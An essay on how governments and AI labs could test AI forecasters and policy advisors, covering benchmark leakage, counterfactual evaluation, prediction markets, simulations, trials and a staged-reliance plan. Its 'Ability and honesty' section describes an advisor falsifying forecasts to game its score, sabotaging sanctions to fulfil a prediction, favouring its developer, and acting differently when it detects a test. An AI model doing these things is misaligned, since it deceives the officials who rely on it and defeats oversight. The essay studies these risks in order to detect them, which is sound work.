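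Among the released models tested, GPT-5.5 showed a sign of leakage at its cutoff date. The others showed no significant sign, but the tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more, so a leak five times the size of the gap of interest could have gone unnoticed.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of reusing, in 2025, an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already had an answer in 2025, it had to be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had settled early in this way. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different fault, which is that nobody would have thought to ask them beforehand. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

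### Frozen copies of the web

In *Bench to the Future*, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) tried to keep searches from revealing the answers. They saved tens of thousands of web pages when they wrote each question, and an AI tested later can read only the pages saved for that question. The second edition (Liptay and colleagues) has 1,417 questions written in October 2025 and settled by the end of that year.

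Using saved copies of pages stops later edits from leaking, but the order of the search results may still give hints about the outcome. FutureSearch says its tool runs a live Google search and then removes any page it hasn't saved. A page that became important only after the event may therefore rank higher than it would have before.

The results suggest that this isn't a large problem. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better when it searched the saved pages itself (0.131) than when it worked from summaries gathered earlier on the live web (0.153), which could be a sign of leakage. But leakage through the search order should have helped the three other models too, and their scores hardly changed.

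Frozen pages don't remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, seemed to use knowledge of later events on the 2025 questions. FutureSearch's third edition therefore uses questions from April and May 2026. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, so the company tested whether it knew the winners of five events that month, such as the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and it got none right. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that knew 30% of such results would miss all five about 17% of the time. FutureSearch also found that the model's lead wasn't concentrated near its cutoff, but by Zhang and Stadie's argument, that can't prove the test was free of leaked knowledge.

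These benchmarks are good for comparing versions of a system quickly. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) also compared agents with the market consensus and found that the best three did slightly better, but on only 54 questions. A live test is still much stronger evidence for the claim that AI beats the best people.

### Scores for each subject

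A fair, leak-free test can still have the wrong mix of questions for the people relying on it. Paleka and colleagues found that about half of a bank of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from one database of armed conflicts, while only 335 questions were about politics and governance. Suppose an AI beats people by 0.03 on 80% of the questions and loses by 0.03 on the 20% that concern politics. It wins by 0.018 overall, so a foreign ministry that looks only at the total will choose the AI, even though people forecast politics better.

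The organizers should report a score for each subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that models' forecasting ability varied sharply by subject, and that giving them news articles improved accuracy in some subjects and reduced it in others. But separate scores require many more questions. About 11% of the questions in the second Bench to the Future are on international security and diplomacy, and with only those 156 or so questions, organizers could reliably detect only gaps in score of about 0.034 or more. Testing ten subjects also creates a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gap by luck, if the subjects are independent.

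Reading individual forecasts can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in an average score. In October 2025, Nigerian university lecturers were on a two-week warning strike, and their leader said the next stage would be "total". Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 72% chance of another long strike by the end of the year. FutureSearch's combined system accounted for the fact that talks were going well and gave 30%. No such strike happened. Human experts who reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts found serious reasoning errors in 24, many of them about leaders' incentives or whether they would carry out their threats. Errors of this kind would matter to a government deciding whether to impose sanctions.

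To test whether skill is general, the organizers can withhold whole subjects. For example, developers might tune their system on elections and inflation without seeing any scored questions about epidemics or border disputes. If the system's lead over people is as large on the withheld subjects, that is good evidence that the lead will carry over to others. The number of subjects matters as well as the number of questions, because an AI with no real advantage would lead on all five withheld subjects about 3% of the time.

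### From months to decades

Organizers can withhold horizons in the same way. Developers could tune a system on questions that resolve within three months, and the organizers could test it on questions that resolve in one year and in two. Everyone's scores will usually get worse at longer horizons, so the useful measure is the AI's lead over people. If that lead shrinks from 0.02 at three months to 0.01 at one year and 0.005 at two years, there is little reason to expect any lead at twenty years. The lead could even reverse, as happened when more capable models forecast measles cases better than less capable ones two weeks ahead but worse twenty weeks ahead.

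A steady lead would be more encouraging, but two years to twenty is still a big extrapolation. Habits such as starting from base rates and avoiding overconfidence should help at any range. Knowledge of slow processes may matter more over decades, which could be why specialists beat generalists at long-range forecasts about nuclear weapons. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters will probably beat the average person at predicting how mass immigration will affect Western society over many decades, but they probably won't beat the smart people a reader already trusts.

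Testing today's models on old events can't quickly settle whether AI forecasts better than people, because the models' training data covers the last fifty years. A model trained only on text from before 1990 would avoid that problem, but it would be too different from current models for its results to apply to them.

Waiting wouldn't fully solve the problem either. The answers to questions about 2046 will depend on a few large shared causes, such as wars, epidemics and the progress of AI. If the paired differences have a correlation of 0.1 between any two questions, a thousand questions provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and adding more would hardly help.

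A government can still check the early steps of a long forecast. An advisor that expects a country to have nuclear weapons by 2046 should be able to estimate how likely the country is to start building an enrichment plant by 2029. If several such short-range forecasts fail, the government has good reason to doubt the long-range one. Success should raise its confidence only a little, because advisors who agree about the plant may still disagree about whether the country will have weapons by 2046.

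## Testing advice when only one course of action is taken

Suppose an AI advisor has beaten the best human team in a forecasting contest with thousands of questions, and a government wants to ask it whether to impose sanctions. The contest scored forecasts against what happened, but the government has to compare what would happen with sanctions and without them, and it will see only one of those outcomes.

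### Why accurate forecasts can lead to bad advice

In a hypothetical record of 100 past crises, half are severe and half are mild. Governments imposed sanctions in 40 of the 50 severe crises and 10 of the 50 mild ones. Sanctions cut the risk of war from 60% to 50% in a severe crisis, and from 10% to 5% in a mild one. The table shows the expected number of wars.

| | Severe crises | Mild crises | All crises |
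|---|---|---|---|
| With sanctions | 20 wars in 40 (50%) | 0.5 in 10 (5%) | 20.5 in 50 (41%) |
| Without sanctions | 6 wars in 10 (60%) | 4 in 40 (10%) | 10 in 50 (20%) |

Sanctions make war less likely in both kinds of crisis. But war follows 41% of crises with sanctions and only 20% of those without, because governments mostly use sanctions when war is already likely.

An advisor that knew only whether a government had imposed sanctions could be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 41% chance of war with sanctions and 20% without. Yet sanctions reduce the risk of war in this example. We'd expect 35 wars if governments had avoided sanctions in all 100 crises and 27.5 if they had always imposed them, compared with 30.5 under the choices they made. A minister who mistook the advisor's forecasts for the effects of sanctions would conclude that sanctions double the risk.

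Looking at severe and mild crises separately solves the problem here because only severity affects both the decision and the risk. Real governments also act on secret intelligence, domestic politics and what their allies will tolerate, which may all be missing from the record.

Knowing how severe each crisis is doesn't guarantee good advice either. Suppose an advisor knows this and forecasts the usual choices correctly, giving 50% for a severe crisis with sanctions and 10% for a mild one without. For the unusual choices, it gives 40% instead of the correct 60% for a severe crisis without sanctions, and 15% instead of 5% for a mild one with them. This advisor would wrongly recommend against sanctions in every crisis. But only 20 of the 100 crises involved an unusual choice, so its expected Brier score would be just 0.005 worse than a perfect advisor's. Telling the two apart reliably would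 take about 1,300 crises. If governments always made the usual choice, no number of crises would be enough.

Ordinary forecasts can still help a government decide where to act. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) points out that predicting outcomes sometimes guides decisions better than estimating effects, because outcomes can be easier to estimate and are often correlated with effects. In the example, sanctions reduce the risk of war by twice as much in a severe crisis as in a mild one. A government that could impose sanctions in only half the crises could use forecasts of war to choose which ones. It would still need other evidence that sanctions work at all.

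### Conditional prediction markets

A conditional prediction market is meant to price each option before anyone chooses. For example, traders might bet on war in two markets, one that cancels all bets unless the government imposes sanctions and another that cancels them if it does. The economist Robin Hanson proposed basing policy on such prices, a system called futarchy. In *Conditional Markets*, he gave the example of comparing the chance of war if the United States moves troops with the chance if it doesn't.

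Traders who couldn't see how severe a crisis was would price war at 41 cents with sanctions and 20 cents without, and the prices would mislead the government just as the forecasts did. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives the example of a market on nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would reflect both the effect of the no-fly zone and what the order revealed about the president. An earlier essay, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, made the same general point.

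Dynomight argues that letting the prices determine the decision doesn't solve this. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it's always heads. The organizers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads. But traders who expect to learn which way coin B lands before the market closes should pay nearly a dollar for it, because they win if it's always heads and get their money back if it isn't. Bolton Bailey ran this market on the prediction site Manifold, and coin B rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

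In that market, the organizers revealed coin B's nature a day before closing, so the final prices were a sound guide. Dynomight then designed a version, which Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, analyzes, where the prices can mislead right up to the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organizers reveal coin B. Half the time, then, the market closes before the truth is out. If p is the chance that coin B is all heads, and traders expect it to keep the higher price until then, a fair price U satisfies

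U = ½p + ½(p + (1 − p)U).

The first term covers an early close, when the contract pays a dollar with probability p. The second covers a reveal, after which the holder gets a dollar for heads and a refund for tails. Solving for U gives 2p/(1 + p), which is about 74 cents when p is 0.59. Coin B would have the higher price even if its chance of heads were only 45%, so the market could choose a much worse option.

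Hanson agrees that these prices mislead but thinks organizers can avoid the problem, which occurs when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. Hanson would let people who have the decision-maker's information trade, and would announce the timing of a decision just before making it. Traders who knew a crisis was severe would price a bet on war at 50 cents with sanctions and 60 cents without, which is the right comparison if nothing else is hidden. A foreign ministry would find this awkward because it would have to let people with access to its secrets bet on war.

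Manifold's users have also used conditional markets to choose moves in a best-of-seven rock-paper-scissors match. They won 4–3, but choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time.

Making some decisions at random is a more reliable fix. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) explains that ordinary scoring rules can't evaluate forecasts about options nobody took. If every option has some chance of being chosen, organizers can divide the reward for a forecast about the chosen option by the chance it had of being chosen. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies this to forecasts of whether scientific findings will hold up. If the organizers repeat a random 5% of the studies, they multiply the payoffs on those studies by 20, so forecasters have the same reason to be accurate about every study.

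The drawback is that decision-makers must sometimes choose an option they believe is worse. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, since dropping a planned change usually does less harm than making an unwanted one. In 50 severe crises, that would mean withholding sanctions in two or three, which would cause an expected 0.25 additional wars. We would learn almost nothing about the effect of sanctions from so few cases, and I doubt any government would agree to withhold them at random.

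### Simulated worlds that can be rerun

In a simulation, researchers can play out both options. IARPA, which sponsored the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, used this approach in a program on counterfactual forecasts. These are claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and most lessons from history depend on them. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that there was little evidence that organizations usually draw the right lessons from experience.

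Tetlock gives an example in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. American conservatives said Reagan won the cold war, and liberals said the Soviet economy was collapsing anyway. Both claims depend on what would have happened if Carter had beaten Reagan in 1980, and nobody can check that.

FOCUS therefore used the video game Civilization V, in which small early events can have large later effects and luck plays a part, as in real history. Hundreds of people forecast how the simulated histories would have gone under different conditions, such as whether the Incas and the Swedes would have gone to war. IARPA credits the program with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past. Tetlock called it a "leap of faith" to assume that people who got better at reasoning about the game would do better in the real world. He thought the ultimate test would be whether they then made better judgments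 about real events.

ForecastBench-Sim, which Lee and colleagues released in June 2026, applies the idea to AI using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game like Civilization. Models read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and forecast what will happen up to turn 270. Researchers can also copy the saved game, change one thing, and continue the game to see how later events differ.

The two changes tested were switching a civilization's government to a republic and giving it 500 extra gold. All nine models in the main comparison forecast the changed world better when told about the change. The average gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. So the models could, at least on average, use information about an intervention, an ability that real-world tournaments can hardly test.

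Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo check on Claude Opus 4.5, to see whether the presence of an "if" alone changed its forecasts. A condition that changed nothing left its Brier score almost the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. With the switch to a republic as the condition, the score worsened to 0.360, so the model was responding to the condition's content and not just its wording. But always answering 50% would have scored a better 0.25, so the model's response was poor advice.

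Forecasts were also less accurate over longer horizons. The nine models' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.287 at 150, then improved slightly to 0.264 at 210. The models answered questions about turn 60 almost perfectly, so misreading the reports doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. A civilization's gold 180 or more turns later fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecast about half the time, rather than the expected 10%. An advisor with the same fault would badly underestimate a government's risk of running out of money.

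None of this shows whether AI is better than people at judging interventions. The ten participants in the human pilot answered 24 questions about amounts in two worlds, but none about either intervention. Their average error was 0.171, and averaging their forecasts reduced it to 0.154. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible ranges would have given an error of 0.152.

A more direct test would have the AI and skilled players choose actions in a simulation game, then replay each choice many times with different luck. Telling a 50% chance of war from a 60% chance takes about 400 replays of each option, which takes little computing. The developers shouldn't have tuned the AI on the game used, and its opponents should adapt. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, so they don't adapt the way a country does when it finds new buyers for its oil. Winning in many different simulated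 worlds would be good evidence of skill at choosing actions, but it wouldn't show that any of those worlds resembles the real one.

### Randomized trials of advice

Organizations can run experiments on decisions they make often, such as which of thousands of shipments a customs agency should search or which of hundreds of security flaws an AI lab should fix first. The customs agency could randomly give half its inspectors AI advice and the rest advice from experienced colleagues, then compare how much contraband each group finds. Randomization makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the agency doesn't have to guess what would have happened with the other kind of advice.

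The organizers should choose the measure of success in advance and count every inspector who was offered the advice, including those who ignored it. If they counted only those who followed it, they might be comparing careful inspectors with careless ones. Counting everyone measures the value of offering advice, which is lower than the value of following it if inspectors reject good suggestions. The organizers should also plan to check the results for strong and weak inspectors separately, because an average can hide harm to one group, as it did among the Kenyan businesses.

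If inspectors talk to one another, the advice will spread to the comparison group and make the benefit look too small. Assigning whole offices, rather than individual inspectors, to receive the advice or not would reduce this problem, but the test would have to be larger to give a clear answer.

A different design tests whose choices are better. The official and the AI each record a choice, and when they disagree, a coin toss decides which one the agency follows. The experiment excludes cases where they agree, because those can't show whose choices are better. If following the official succeeds half the time, it would take about 770 disagreements to reliably detect that following the AI succeeds 60% of the time. The coin toss is easiest to defend when reasonable people disagree about the case and a mistake wouldn't do much harm.

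A good result would justify relying on the AI for decisions of that kind. It would be weak evidence about sanctions against a nuclear power, because such cases are rare, the target responds to the advice, and a mistake could be catastrophic.

### Consistency checks

An advisor's answers can contradict one another even when nobody knows which is right. Suppose it puts the chance of sanctions at 50%, the chance of war at 41% with sanctions and 20% without, and the overall chance of war at 40%. The first three numbers imply an overall chance of 30.5%. Someone betting against the advisor at these odds could guarantee a profit of 9.5 cents on each contract that pays $1 if war breaks out.

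*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is. Scores on some of its checks correlated strongly with Brier scores across the forecasters it tested, so those checks are useful for finding bad forecasters early. Testers can run thousands of them in a day without waiting for events.

Passing the consistency test is much weaker evidence of good advice. If the advisor changed its overall figure to 30.5%, its answers would be consistent, but it would still be a mistake to read 41% and 20% as effects.

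A better check is to ask the advisor directly about effects. An advisor might claim that imposing sanctions lowers the risk of war in severe crises and in mild ones, but raises it in crises as a whole. Sanctions can't have that effect, because they don't change how many crises were severe to begin with. The same pattern can appear in records of what happened after sanctions, as the example shows, and an advisor that makes this claim is mistaking that pattern for an effect of sanctions.

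### Scoring against other judgments

When no outcome will ever settle a question, as with questions about actions nobody will take, testers can score an advisor against somebody else's judgment. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters try to predict what another skilled group will forecast. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, each team's best strategy is to aim for it too.

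Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested reciprocal scoring on questions that were later resolved. They randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to ordinary scoring against the outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group, which is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to forecast well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose also using it to judge explanations and policy options.

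But reciprocal scoring can't show that an AI is better than the group it predicts. Suppose the superforecasters put the chance that a policy works at 10%, and the AI has good reason to believe 40%. The AI would score best by answering 10%. In 2022, the method would have rewarded an AI for sharing the superforecasters' low expectations of AI progress. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that when prediction markets settle without an outcome, they reward honesty only if participants held the same beliefs before getting their private information.

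Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasters on evidence the decision-maker already has. A ministry with a secret report on whether the target's business leaders want to compromise could ask its advisors to predict the report's conclusion. It could score them immediately and still choose whichever option looked best. The method has worked in simulations, but it requires that the report be informative about the options and that the advisors have not seen it.

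Ozzie Gooen has suggested recording an advisor's recommendation today and having the most trusted AI available in ten years rate how good it was. Meanwhile, forecasters would predict the rating, so the government would have some guidance without waiting ten years. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a precedent with a human judge, in which forecasters predicted how the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand would evaluate various claims, and she checked only a random sample of them.

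A later AI might have declassified archives and a much better understanding of how sanctions work, but it still couldn't observe what would have happened under the option the government rejected. It might also share today's models' mistakes if it was trained on their answers. Before relying on its grades, a government should have it grade advice given in simulated worlds and check those grades against replays. The government should also seal a record of what the original advisor knew, so that the later AI doesn't penalize a sensible recommendation that turned out badly by chance.

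### Ability and honesty

All these tests measure how good an advisor's answers are under test conditions. An advisor could be very good at strategy and still give a government answers that serve some other purpose.

An advisor scored only on the option the government picks can improve its record by steering the government toward a predictable failure. Suppose a negotiation has a 60% chance of success and a threat has a 5% chance. If the advisor forecasts both honestly and the government negotiates, its expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If it falsely gives the negotiation a 2% chance, the government makes the threat, and the advisor's honest 5% forecast has an expected score of 0.0475. Training an AI on such scores could produce this behavior without anyone intending it. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites a related result by Othman and Sandholm, in which a fully informed trader with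 no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse option to win.

An advisor can also affect the outcome after forecasting it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models traders who can change the outcome they bet on. An AI that forecasts that sanctions will fail and then helps write them could make its forecast come true by leaving a loophole. Using a separate system from a different developer to score the forecasts and draft the sanctions would reduce this risk.

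An advisor's bias toward its developer would be even harder to detect from an average score. If its forecasts are ten percentage points off on the 1% of questions that affect the developer's profits, its overall Brier score worsens by 0.0001. Testers should examine those questions separately. They can swap the developer's name for a rival's and see whether the advice changes, or compare the answers with those of rival models. An AI lab that asks its own model whether to release that model has the same problem, and should also ask a competitor's model.

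The hardest case is an advisor that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. If it can always tell, even a thousand good answers are no evidence of what it will do with a real decision. Disguising tests as ordinary requests helps. If an advisor handles 300 disguised cases without a failure and didn't recognize them as tests, its failure rate on such cases is probably below 1%. But testers can't make a disguised case as consequential as a real war, and an advisor could use that difference to recognize the test.

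Carl Shulman expects interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to help here. According to 80,000 Hours, he hopes that interpretability and better tests will together show which AI systems have superhuman judgment and give consistently trustworthy advice. If researchers could see that a model had internally estimated a 60% chance of success before reporting 2%, they could catch the false forecast above without running the negotiation. They would first have to show that their tools find biases deliberately planted in other models, and a bias that arose by accident might be harder to find. Interpretability also couldn't show that the model's internal estimate was right.

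Even an able and honest advisor with an excellent record may miss an option that nobody listed. A government also can't use that record to decide how much hardship abroad it should accept to reduce the risk of war. And if a rival learns how the advisor thinks, it may start exploiting the advisor's habits, which would make past results a worse guide to future performance.

### A staged test

A government or an AI lab could increase its reliance on AI advice in steps, with a condition for each step. The thresholds in the table are suggestions, and the institution should set its own before it sees any results.

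| Test | Result that would justify more reliance | What the institution could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Live forecasts against the best available human team, scored by subject | The whole 95% interval for the AI's lead is above zero in the relevant subject | Prefer its forecasts in that subject |
| Choices in unfamiliar simulated worlds with adaptive rivals, each replayed hundreds of times | Its choices lead to clearly better average results than those of skilled people, in several kinds of world | Ask it to propose and compare options |
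| Sealed advice on real decisions, mixed with disguised tests | No contradictions or name swaps change its advice, and no disguised test reveals dishonesty | Show officials its advice before they decide |
| A coin toss between the AI's choice and the official's on routine decisions where they disagree | The AI's choices do better on a measure fixed in advance, without serious harm to any group | Follow its advice by default on those decisions |
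| Records of its advice on major decisions, with forecasts of the early effects of each option | Over many decisions, its forecasts for the chosen options beat those of advisers who disagreed | Give its advice more weight, while people still decide |

If the AI only ties with the human team at forecasting, the institution might still use it because it is faster and cheaper, provided the test was large enough to rule out a serious disadvantage. The simulated worlds should include questions about amounts as well as yes-or-no questions, because Merrill and colleagues found that very large errors could go undetected in yes-or-no scores.

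With sealed advice, a foreign ministry's AI would record its recommendation on sanctions before ministers decide, and officials wouldn't see it until afterwards. This keeps the AI from influencing the decision while its honesty is still in doubt. An AI lab could do the same when deciding which experiments to fund or whether a model is safe enough to release.

The test in the last row of the table is the weakest. A country's oil exports may fall by a third after sanctions, as the AI forecast, but they might have fallen anyway, and the country might still invade. Even many such successes would not justify letting the AI decide whether to go to war, because the institution would still not know what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

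Testing should restart from the first test after any major change to the model or its search tools, since the earlier results came from a different system. Developers now release new models every few months, and a trial with 770 disagreements could easily take longer than that. An institution that wants a properly tested advisor may therefore have to keep using an older model after better ones are available.
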